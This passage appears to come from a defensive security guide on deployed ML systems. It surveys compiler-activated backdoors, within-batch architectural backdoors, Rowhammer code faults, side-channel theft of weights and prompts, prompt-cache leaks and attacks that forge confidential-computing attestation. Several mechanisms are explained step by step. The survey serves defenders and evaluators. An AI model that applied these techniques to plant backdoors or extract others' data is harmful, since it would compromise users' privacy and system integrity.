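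The image trigger covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colour channels. Each of the 300 values either equals a base value or differs from it by one level, a difference nobody can see. A defender would have to try up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns to find the trigger by guessing.

The text trigger is weaker. It consists of the gaps between seven uses of the word "and". Each gap has up to nine possible lengths, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. The chosen one doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data are unlikely to reveal it. But a defender who knew the scheme and could test 1,000 texts a second could try them all in about 80 minutes.

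Clifford and colleagues also looked for their own backdoor in the compiled program. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a decompiled function of 12,000 lines, and they concluded that finding it was intractable in general but possible for someone who knew what to look for. Running every input twice, once with slight noise, might expose a trigger that the noise destroys, but this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. They argue that the real remedy is provenance, or proof of how each component was made, and that a digital signature isn't enough because it only shows who supplied the file.

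This attacker needs a lot of access. The victim must download a model that the attacker has compiled, use the attacker's compiler, or use a compiler whose developers have accepted the attacker's code. The last is plausible. Clifford and colleagues point out that somebody had recently added a malicious dependency to PyTorch.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs much less, because it doesn't tamper with the compiler. The attacker only publishes a model, and the victim compiles it with genuine software. Compilers merge and reorder operations to save time, which changes how the results are rounded. In ordinary models, the change was always below a millionth and didn't alter the label on any of the 100 images tested per model.

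The attack makes a model sensitive to that tiny difference. Suppose the trigger raises a value inside the network to 0.5000001 before compilation and 0.5000003 afterwards. If the network subtracts 0.5000002 and then applies ReLU, the original model passes on zero but the compiled one passes on a small positive number. Later layers can amplify that number until it determines the answer. Szász and colleagues similarly used networks that detected the order of the arithmetic to mislead verifiers.

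Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger had no more effect than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models similarly to clean ones. After compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class in 96.6% to 100% of cases. On images without the trigger, the compiled and original models agreed more than 99.9% of the time, so the compiled models would pass the usual check, which compares the two on ordinary data.

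The attacker can also target one configuration. A version built for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU succeeded 99.8% of the time there, but only about 10.8% of the time in five other configurations, including the same compiler on a CPU. With ten classes, 10.8% is roughly chance. If the clinic compiled the model for a CPU test machine and then deployed it on a GPU, even testing with the right trigger would not reveal the attack.

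Fine-tuning the model before compiling it partially defends against the attack. For two ten-class models, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%.

The same study reports "natural triggers" in 31 of the 100 most popular models it took from Hugging Face, with no attacker involved. This is good evidence that genuine compilers change some answers, but weak evidence that popular models contain anything an attacker could use. The search started by adjusting images until the model's top two classes were almost tied, so that any rounding difference could change the answer. The triggers were also large, and nobody chose the class they produce.

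### Faults in code

An attacker can also corrupt legitimate software while it runs. Two studies used Rowhammer to flip bits in program code held in ordinary computer memory. *GPUBreach* later altered NVIDIA's arithmetic library on a GPU in a similar way.

*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2024, targeted library code that both PyTorch and TensorFlow use. Flipping a single bit of this code reduced four image classifiers to random guessing. Flipping the same vulnerable bits was about equally effective against different models because the models shared the library. The attacker therefore needs to know which library the victim runs but nothing about the weights, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent the attack.

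*Compiled Models, Built-in Exploits*, presented at NDSS in 2025, examined 16 models that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. It assumes an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its weights. On real memory, an average of 1.4 bit flips was enough to reduce a model to guessing. This included models with integer weights, which had needed many more flips in earlier attacks on the weights.

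A single bit flip can do more damage in code than in a weight. Suppose a loop adds up 512 products, and the program stores that count in binary as a 1 followed by nine zeros. Flipping the 1 changes the count to zero, so the loop never runs and every term of the sum is lost. A flip in an 8-bit weight would change only one term.

A checksum of the weights would miss both attacks. But program code, like the weights, shouldn't change while the server is running, so the owner can also compare it with a trusted copy. A handful of test images will also reveal a model reduced to guessing. A code fault that changes only a few answers would be harder to detect, and neither study tried to produce one.

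### Other people's requests

Servers usually process several requests together as a batch because this uses the GPU more efficiently. A batch is like a table with one row per request, and a normal model handles each row separately. But the model's architecture, its list of operations, can include one that copies values from one row to another.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. Their attacker designs the architecture and later sends requests like any other user. When one of those requests shares a batch with a victim's, the attacker can steal the victim's data or control the answer the victim receives. On the clinic's server, the attacker could read or replace a patient's result. The weights can be ordinary because the backdoor is in the connections between operations.

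To detect this, the clinic would need to send the same image in many different batches and check whether the answer changes, because testing one image at a time would never reveal it. The check needs some tolerance, since even a system that hasn't been tampered with can give slightly different answers when the batch size changes the order of the arithmetic. Küchler and colleagues propose analysing the architecture instead, to prove that no information passes from one row of the batch to another.

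Applying this analysis to models on Hugging Face revealed more than 200 that leaked information between requests by accident. The cause was dynamic quantization, which chooses the rounding step while the model runs. Suppose the step is the largest value in the batch divided by 127. If that value is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and 0.034 rounds to 0.03. If another user's request in the same batch contains 12.7, the step becomes 0.1 and 0.034 rounds to zero. One user's data can therefore change another's calculation, though with far less control than a deliberate backdoor gives.

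In the last step, the serving software returns the answers. In *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025), researchers at the security company Wiz reported that a remote attacker with no account could combine several flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's serving software, to run programs on the server. The attacker could then steal models or alter their responses. NVIDIA has fixed the flaws.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Oligo Security, November 2025) reports a real attack campaign against servers running Ray, a system for spreading AI work across many machines. The attackers broke in through an interface that accepts programs without requiring a password. Ray's developers expect operators to keep that interface off the open internet, but many hadn't. The attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The same access would have let them change a model's answers, though stolen computing time is easier to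 sell.

### Faults during training

All the attacks so far act on a finished model. An attacker who can reach the machine during training can instead plant a backdoor in the weights without altering the training data. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) studied this in *FooBaR*, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

The attacker picks a target digit, say 8. During training, whenever the machine processes certain images of an 8, the attacker makes it skip an instruction so that chosen neurons output zero. The network learns to associate zeros in those neurons with the digit 8. Later, without causing any more faults, the attacker calculates an image that makes the same neurons output zero, and the network classifies it as an 8, even if it looks like a noisy picture of an aeroplane.

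With 25 neurons attacked in a simple network, 60% to 100% of these images produced the target digit. The attacked networks scored 96.9% to 98.0% on normal digits, compared with about 97.3% for a clean one. In a convolutional network, the attack worked when the faults covered 20% or 40% of the neurons in one layer, but at 60% and above the researchers couldn't find any image that met all the conditions.

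The result resembles poisoning, but the access is different:

| | Poisoning | *FooBaR* |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training examples | Calculations during training |
| What the attacker must reach | The data, before training | The machine, while it trains |
| Would an audit of the data find it? | Possibly | No |
| What activates it later | A trigger the attacker chose | An image calculated from some of the trained weights |

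A poisoner can edit some files once, but the attacker in *FooBaR* has to fault the right calculations repeatedly. The standard digit dataset has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and Breier and colleagues faulted half of those for the target digit. With 25 neurons, that comes to roughly 75,000 faults in each pass through the data, all timed to the right images. They simulated the faults in software. Producing that many on a busy training server would be much harder, and processing images in parallel batches would make the timing harder still.

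The attacker must also learn some of the trained weights, for instance through a side channel. Retraining the model without faults removes the backdoor. Poisoning the training data is easier for anyone who can reach it. But *FooBaR* shows that a model can contain a backdoor even when its training data is clean and the training program is correct.

### Testing what users will get

Evaluators should test the system in the form that users will reach, compressed and compiled, on the same type of processor and behind the same serving software. A result for the full-precision model is still useful, but evaluators should report that it covers only that version.

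Comparing the full-precision and deployed versions of a model on the same inputs works well against attacks that compression activates, because they need no secret trigger. The clinic can look for differences between the two versions' responses, including extra actions and changes of tone. The comparison works much less well against a compiler backdoor, since no realistic set of tests will contain the trigger. To guard against a backdoor of this kind, the clinic depends mostly on knowing where its compiler and models came from.

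Since a change of format or processor can switch an attack on or off, the evaluation should record:

- a checksum of the model file, its architecture and its source;
- the compression format, and the version and settings of the tool that produced it;
- the compiler version, its settings and a checksum of the compiled program;
- the versions of the drivers, numerical libraries and preprocessing code;
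- the processor model, the serving software and the batch settings;
- for an agent, the full list of tools it can call.

Such a record describes the machine that the clinic tested. Proving that the live server runs the same software requires attestation. The clinic can also use the record to see when its test results no longer apply. If the provider updates the compiler, for example, the earlier results describe a different system, and the clinic needs to run the tests again.

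## Checking what the machine leaks

An attacker who only watches the machine doesn't change the weights, the program or the answers, so checksums and test images can't detect the attack. The attacker uses side channels, which are physical or timing effects that depend on the data the machine is processing, and can learn the model's weights or a user's prompt from them. A stolen copy of the model also makes it easier to find inputs that fool the original.

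### How a computation leaks information

Timing can show which activation function a network uses, because ReLU only compares a number with zero, while other functions need a longer calculation.

A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emission vary with the numbers it is processing. The chip draws more current when more of its bits change, and the current produces a weak electromagnetic field around it.

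**Shared caches.** A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and code. An attacker can remove a piece of shared library code from the cache, wait, and then time how long it takes to read that code again. A fast read means another program used the code in the meantime.

A program releases its memory when it finishes. If nothing clears that memory, the next program to receive it can read whatever data is still there.

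**Packet sizes.** Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length. If a chatbot sends each word as soon as the model produces it, the packet containing "malignant" is three bytes longer than the one containing "benign".

| What the observer measures | Where the observer must stand | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Any user, for large differences; a program on the machine, for small ones | Activation functions; whether somebody else sent the same prompt |
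| Power use | At the device, with measuring equipment | Layers, inputs, weights |
| Electromagnetic emission | Usually at the device, with a probe near the chip | Layers, weights, prompts |
| Shared cache | In a program on the same machine | Architecture, words in a prompt |
| Leftover memory | In the program that gets the memory next | Anything the last program left |
| Size and timing of packets | On the network path, like a Wi-Fi operator or internet provider | The topic of a conversation, which model is answering |

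### Stealing the model

The architecture is the easiest part of a model to steal, because each type of layer runs different code and moves a different amount of data. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes earlier work that used a shared cache to narrow 10³⁵ possible architectures down to 16. Its own attack, DeepRecon, monitored which machine learning framework functions the victim called. *NeuroPlug* (2024) lists other attacks that inferred the architecture from the volume and timing of memory traffic.

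Weights are harder to recover. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered both the design and the weights of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest types of network. Once they knew the design, they could recover an input from a single measurement.

Attacks on weights mostly use correlation. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its emission rises with the number of 1s in the binary result. With a weight of 3, the results are 3, 9, 15 and 21, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. With a weight of 5, the counts are 2, 4, 3 and 3. The attacker makes such a list for every possible weight and picks the weight whose list correlates best with the measurements. A weight of 6 gives the same counts as 3, because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end. The attacker needs later steps of the calculation to tell those two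 weights apart.

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered model parameters from two NVIDIA Jetson computers, small devices with a GPU that manufacturers put in cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink and held a probe beside the chip. They assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture and had an identical device to practise on. From the older Jetson they recovered 9,564 parameters in the first two layers of an image classifier, using up to 20 million recordings that took ten days to collect, and from the newer one they recovered 316 parameters.

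Each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes of computing. At that rate, a million weights would take one GPU more than 11 years, though the work can be split among many GPUs. Horvath and colleagues said they lacked the resources to copy the full model, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. They expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than the first two.

That expectation was wrong for trained networks. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker who sees the bit counts without noise. Even so, the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the network's depth. An eight-layer network needed 5,000 for a copy of about the same accuracy, and an 11-layer one needed 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 weren't enough, and the attempt cost more than $5,000 in computing. The same method finds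 the key of AES, a standard cipher, with fewer than ten recordings.

Rounding causes part of the trouble. In FP16, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. Once a running sum has reached 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so two different weights produce the same sum and no measurement at that step can distinguish them. Deeper layers also receive less varied data, which gives the attacker fewer distinct cases to compare. The networks in *BarraCUDA* had random weights, so the problem didn't show up there.

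With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million recordings. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet recovered the exact weights of a complete, realistic network this way. A failure under ideal conditions is fairly strong evidence about this method but little evidence about others. *Kraken* (2026) also measures emissions farther from the chip, though according to Qaiss and colleagues it assumes that the attacker already knows the preceding weights.

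*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) describes a different attack, which needs no equipment near the machine. The attacker is a co-tenant who uses Rowhammer to read memory. A weak cell holding a 0 flips reliably only if the cells directly above and below it hold a 1. The attacker therefore puts a 0 in a weak cell of their own memory, arranges for the victim's weights to be stored next to it, and hammers. If the 0 flips, the attacker learns that the neighbouring bit of the weight was a 1, without ever changing the victim's memory.

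The test machine was a desktop with older DDR3 memory, running an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. After 4,000 rounds of hammering, the attacker had recovered the leading bit of about 90% of the weights. In each layer, between 55% and 63% of the weights had leaked completely.

| Study | Architecture | Weights recovered | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Recovered | Those of a simple network | Measurements at the device |
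| Rakin and colleagues | Assumed known | Leading bit of about 90%; all bits of more than half | Co-tenant; 10.4 days for leading bits, 17.3 for all bits |
| Horvath and colleagues | Assumed known | 9,564 parameters, out of millions | Probe at the device; 10 days of recording |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Assumed known | Working approximations of two networks, but not of ResNet-18 | Simulation without noise; 5,000 to 200,000 recordings |

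None of these attacks produced an exact copy of a large trained model. An attacker who gains control of GPU memory, as in *GPUBreach*, can read out the weights in minutes.

### Reading users' prompts

Packet sizes are the easiest leak to exploit because the observer needs no access to the server. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of streamed words to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

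In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. They sent each of 28 commercial language models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2% and a perfect 100% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without false alarms. According to the text, scores exceeded 98% for 17 models, but the results table shows only 12.

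McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 of the models, an observer conducting surveillance could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about the topic with no false alarms, if one conversation in 10,000 is about it. That projection rests on a small sample, since the published figures fit a test with no false alarms among about 2,340 unrelated questions. A single false alarm in that test would imply about four per 10,000 conversations. If the observer found 20% of the target conversations, only about 4.5% of the conversations flagged would then be about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, and they tested only one topic. But their classifiers kept improving with more training data, which a government or internet provider could collect.

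Researchers began telling providers about the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed piece of a response. This padding lowered the attack's score against one Microsoft-hosted model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time lowered the score against another model from 98.2% to 94.8%. Dummy packets had a similar effect but doubled or tripled the traffic. The first two fixes add little overhead and are worth having, but a clinic that considers the topic of a conversation confidential shouldn't rely on them.

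Prompt caches leak information about one customer's prompts to other customers of the same provider. A language model does a lot of computation on a prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the stored results and answer sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that common serving programs look up these results by the text alone, with no record of who sent it. Another customer who sends the same opening text therefore gets a faster reply, and learns from the speed that somebody else sent it recently.

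Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. For each test they compared 250 response times for prompts that should have been in the cache with 250 for random prompts. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of them one customer's prompt sped up another's. An attacker would mostly have scored around 0.8 at detecting this, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The prompts were 5,000 tokens long, and detection got worse with shorter prompts until it was no better than guessing.

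The attacker can only confirm a guess. Gu and colleagues tried to recover a stranger's prompt one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, since the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache. The risk is greater where most of the text is predictable. If a clinic sends a long standard form in which only the diagnosis changes, an attacker who knows the form could try a list of diagnoses. *Mirage* (2026) describes such probes.

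At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them. Keeping a separate cache for each user stops the leak between users and preserves most of the speed. Fahey (2026) writes in *CacheProbe* that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation, but asks whether a reseller undoes this by sending all its customers' requests through one account. The clinic should ask the same question if it buys access through a reseller. It can also use two accounts to run Gu and colleagues' test, which cost them at most about $8 each time.

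Running a model locally avoids both leaks but allows others. On Apple chips, the CPU and GPU share a cache, and *SLAC* (2026) describes how another program on the computer can use it to recover keywords from a prompt and parts of the response. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used electromagnetic recordings of a small device running a language model to recover a secret word from each prompt. The attack succeeded on 88.7% of 1,024 prompts, but every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and the secret word, so the result doesn't show that the attack could recover a doctor's long question.

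### From a leak to a stronger evasion attack

A black-box attacker who wants to fool an image classifier has to send many trial images to the service. The owner can limit requests or notice a long series of nearly identical images. An attacker with a copy of the model can run all the trials offline, using the copy's gradients, and send only the finished image. If the copy resembles the original closely enough, that image usually fools the original too.

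Rakin and colleagues measured how much their leaked bits helped with this. The victim was the ResNet-18 described above, which classified 93.16% of ordinary test images correctly. The attacker knew the architecture and had 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the training set, but never saw the victim's outputs. The attacker trained a substitute model on those images, using the leaked bits to restrict the range of each weight, and then altered the test images to raise the substitute's error, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range.

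| What the attacker knew | Time spent leaking | How often substitute and victim agreed | Victim's accuracy on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | None | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| Some leading bits | 3.9 days | 78.24% | 54.80% |
| More leading bits | 7.8 days | 86.97% | 12.49% |
| About 90% of leading bits | 10.4 days | 90.60% | 2.21% |
| The most complete leak, all bit positions | 17.3 days | 90.64% | 1.89% |
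| The whole model | – | 100% | 0% |

Before the leak, the attack made the victim model misclassify roughly a third of the images it otherwise classified correctly. After 10.4 days, the attack succeeded on about 98% of them. The substitute model still labelled nearly one ordinary image in ten differently from the victim, so the attacker didn't need an exact copy. Most of the gain came between the fourth and eighth days. Slowing the leak therefore helps if the owner replaces the model often enough, but hardly helps if the model stays in service for months.

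The improvement varied between models. For VGG-11, the same 10.4 days lowered accuracy on altered images from 62.08% to 26.44%, while an attacker with the whole model lowered it to 4.63%. On larger images of traffic signs, attacks using the best substitute still fell 39 percentage points short of those using the whole model.

The comparison also exaggerates the advantage over a realistic black-box attacker, because the attacker in the first row couldn't query the victim. One who could would probably have done better than 62.58%. These victims also had no effective defence, since full knowledge brought the accuracy of ResNet-18 down to zero. *DeepSteal* therefore doesn't show a leak defeating a model trained to resist manipulated inputs, though it does show how much apparent robustness can come from the attacker's ignorance.

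Suppose the clinic reports that its classifier keeps 62% accuracy under attack, but has tested it only with images prepared on a substitute model. A co-tenant could use a leak to invalidate that figure in under two weeks, without changing the classifier. If the clinic had given its testers the weights, they would have reported 0% accuracy, and a leak could not have lowered that figure.

Recovering part of the model can also help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, retrained the rest, and used the resulting model to prepare altered images. The more layers they had recovered, the more often those images fooled the original model. The early layers are the easiest to recover, so an attacker who gives up halfway through a deep network still gains something.

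### When the weights are already public

An open-weight model has no secret weights, so attacks that steal them don't apply. Testing its robustness is also simpler, because the tester should assume from the start that the attacker has a copy.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't protect the people who use it. Gu and colleagues found seven providers that shared caches between customers, and five of them were serving open-weight Llama models at the time. Public weights can even help an attacker read prompts. In *SLAC*, when the cache measurements fit several possible words, the attacker runs a local copy of the same model to see which is most likely to come next. An observer can also use encrypted traffic to identify which model a service runs. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), identification was 93.2% accurate, and still 69.5% accurate after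 users reworded their prompts.

Owners often keep other parts secret too, such as the clinic's fine-tuned weights. An attacker would start from the public version and look for the differences. This should be easier than starting from nothing, but none of the extraction studies above tried it.

Many services also start every conversation with private instructions, such as rules about what the model must refuse. A prompt cache is especially likely to hold this text because it is the same every time. If strangers share that cache, an attacker with a suspected copy of the instructions could check whether the copy is genuine.

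## Protecting the machine and proving what it runs

The clinic can make many of these attacks harder without modifying the model. It can change who shares its hardware, what can access its memory and which software it accepts. The measures below are ordered roughly from simple to demanding, and each still requires the clinic to trust somebody.

### Renting the whole machine

Renting a whole GPU, or better, a whole server, prevents Rowhammer and cache attacks by other customers because they no longer share the hardware. The clinic must still trust its own programs and the cloud operator. The extra cost comes mostly from idle time. A clinic that uses its GPU 20% of the day pays about five times as much per image as it would if it shared the card and paid only for the time it used.

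Splitting a card into partitions is cheaper than using separate cards, but the partitions still share some circuits. *PAGE404* (2026) examined Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA product that joins a CPU to a GPU, and found that the hardware for moving memory pages between them weakens the isolation between partitions. The paper's reviewers noted that the attacks didn't recover any language model's inputs or outputs and might not carry over to other designs. The weakened isolation is a good reason not to treat a partition as equal to a separate card, but it doesn't establish that someone using another partition could read a patient's record.

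### Limiting what devices can reach

A GPU copies data to and from main memory without involving the CPU. This is fast, but an unrestricted device could read or overwrite anything there, including the operating system. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this by checking each address a device requests against a table that the operating system has prepared for that device. If the table has no entry for the address, the IOMMU blocks the request. For example, if the driver has granted the GPU only pages 100 to 199, a request for page 500 fails.

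An IOMMU stops a compromised device from reaching the rest of the computer, as long as the operating system fills in the table of permitted pages correctly and the driver treats whatever the device writes on those pages as untrusted. NVIDIA's driver trusted that data, which is how *GPUBreach* got past an active IOMMU. Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice.

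The IOMMU also checks only addresses, and Rowhammer flips bits in memory next to the address being accessed. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes a device that flipped bits in a computer's DDR4 main memory by sending carefully timed requests through a PCIe slot or a Thunderbolt port. The paper presents this as a possible way around the IOMMU, because a permitted request could in principle disturb a row that the device isn't allowed to access. An attacker would need to plug in a device. The clinic should still turn the IOMMU on, because two of the published GPU attacks need it to be off.

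### Signed files and measured start-up

A digital signature on a file protects against an attacker who tampers with the download, but not against a supplier who signs something malicious or loses the signing key.

Reproducible builds reduce how much users must trust the supplier. Developers ensure that the same source code always produces an identical program, so several parties can build it and compare checksums. If an attacker tampers with one build server, its checksum won't match the others. The parties must still trust the source code, and the comparison wouldn't detect a backdoored compiler that they all use. Compressing a model can often be repeated bit for bit, though training one usually can't. The clinic can therefore take a model it trusts, quantize it on two separate machines, and check that the files match.

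Even a good file on the disk doesn't prove that the computer started with it. In a measured start-up, each piece of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. A security chip combines the hashes in a register that programs can't set directly. They can only extend it:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component),

where H is the hash function. If the firmware, boot loader and operating system load in that order, the final value depends on all three and on their order. A doctored boot loader changes the value, and nothing it does afterwards can change the value back, because that would mean finding an input that gives a chosen hash. The clinic can compare the register with the value from a known good start.

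This detects changes to the disk, such as those an intruder makes to survive a restart. It doesn't stop a cloud administrator, who can let the machine start properly and then read or edit its memory.

### Shutting out the operator

A trusted execution environment is meant to keep out the host's administrator. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer normally rents. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that the host's software can't read, and blocks the host from changing that memory. The industry calls this approach "confidential computing".

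A large model also needs a GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, available since the H100, the protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt that memory. NVIDIA relies on the memory being in the same package as the processor, where it is hard to attach a probe.

The clinic now trusts the chip makers, their firmware and everything that runs inside the protected virtual machine, including its own web server. It also depends on the operator to keep the service running, because encryption can't stop anyone from switching off the power.

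Running a GPU in confidential mode slows it moderately. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead on the H100 of less than 7% for most ordinary language-model queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the overhead came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, so work that moves a lot of data slows down more. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Martinez Ibarra and colleagues found that swapping one model for another took longer in confidential mode. A clinic would therefore hardly notice the slowdown if it kept a single model loaded, but might if it rotated among ten.

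Benchmarks of this sort do not test security. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers a server with eight newer B200 GPUs, assumes the protection works and measures only its performance overhead. The measurements exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

### How attestation works

The clinic can't see the server, so before sending an X-ray, it needs evidence that the protected virtual machine is real. Attestation provides that evidence in five steps.

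1. **The key.** The manufacturer gives each processor a secret from which the chip derives a signing key, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **The measurement.** When the virtual machine starts, the processor or its trusted firmware hashes the initial contents of its memory.
3. **The report.** The clinic's computer sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, that number and a public key that the program inside has just created. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
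4. **The check.** The clinic's computer verifies the signature and the certificates, confirms that the firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. **The decision.** If everything matches, it encrypts the X-ray with the public key from the report. Only the attested program should have the private key to open it.

A GPU provides another report, in the form of signed evidence. The program in the virtual machine requests this evidence and sends the GPU the weights and images only if the evidence passes the program's checks. The clinic's confidence in the GPU therefore depends on its confidence in that program.

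If the supplier simply announces the expected measurement used in step 4, the clinic learns only that the server runs whatever the supplier wanted. With a reproducible build, the clinic or an auditor can compute that measurement from the source code.

A virtual machine typically loads a large model from disk after it starts, so the initial measurement doesn't cover the weights. To cover them, the measured program must contain the model's checksum and refuse to load any file that doesn't match it.

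Even a perfect attestation report covers only the moment of loading. If a bit in the weights flips an hour later, the measurement stays the same and the next report doesn't show the change. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) tries to extend attestation to cover Rowhammer, but the reports that customers get today don't cover it. A measurement also doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy. A compiled model with a backdoor has a hash like any other, and attestation will confirm that the server runs it.

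The connection can also fail to protect the client's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for web traffic. In the attack, the client checks a genuine report from a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Clients therefore need the most careful implementation at step 5, because a valid report does little to protect data sent to another machine.

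### Boards between the processor and its memory

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. A fourth followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What the board does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory; also breaks SEV-SNP |
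| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Watches traffic | An SGX attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Watches traffic | SGX and TDX attestation keys; signing keys from a SEV-SNP machine |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Drops writes | Forged TDX attestation; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit how servers encrypt memory. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when it repeats, which is enough to steal a signing key.

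To sign a message, the program picks a secret number k that it uses once. In simplified form, the signature contains two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) / k,

where h is the hash of the message and d the permanent private key. (Real signatures do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.) Anyone who learns k can solve for d = (s × k − h) / r. With h = 4, r = 2, d = 3 and k = 5, the signature has s = 10/5 = 2, and the observer recovers d = (2 × 5 − 4)/2 = 3.

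The signing program handles k a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table for each group of bits. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded what each entry looked like in encrypted form, then recognised the entries as the program used them. They needed only one signature to recover Intel's attestation key. They used an outdated logic analyser and second-hand parts, though earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. They also had to modify the operating system to steer the right data to the one memory channel they could watch, which a cloud operator could do easily but a passing technician probably couldn't.

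With the stolen key, an attacker can sign any report on any computer, so the damage extends well beyond the machine it was stolen from. If the clinic's software accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can impersonate the clinic's server from another computer elsewhere, even if the server stands in a guarded hall that no attacker ever enters.

Chuang and colleagues used the same key to bypass NVIDIA's confidential computing. They forged the processor's report and attached genuine GPU evidence from a different computer. Their machine then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model interface with no protection. They didn't need to break the GPU because they had broken the processor, whose report was supposed to verify the program checking the GPU.

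Battering RAM is a more active attack. The board behaves normally during the computer's start-up checks, and only later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). DDR5 blocks that attack, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which makes the memory module ignore a write and hides the error from the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because server memory encryption doesn't check that data is current.

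Researchers used the board to forge attestation on TDX. When Intel's trusted firmware sets up a new page table, it first writes empty entries. The board drops those writes, so entries that the attacker left there earlier survive. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach its launch measurement and replace it with that of an honest program. The resulting attestation report carries a valid signature, and revoking keys wouldn't help because no key has leaked. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, once, to install the board.

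### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that interposer attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it didn't plan to issue a vulnerability number for Battering RAM or WireTap. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position and adds the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the affected processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies responded the same way to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which also describes the effect on AMD's processors as more limited.

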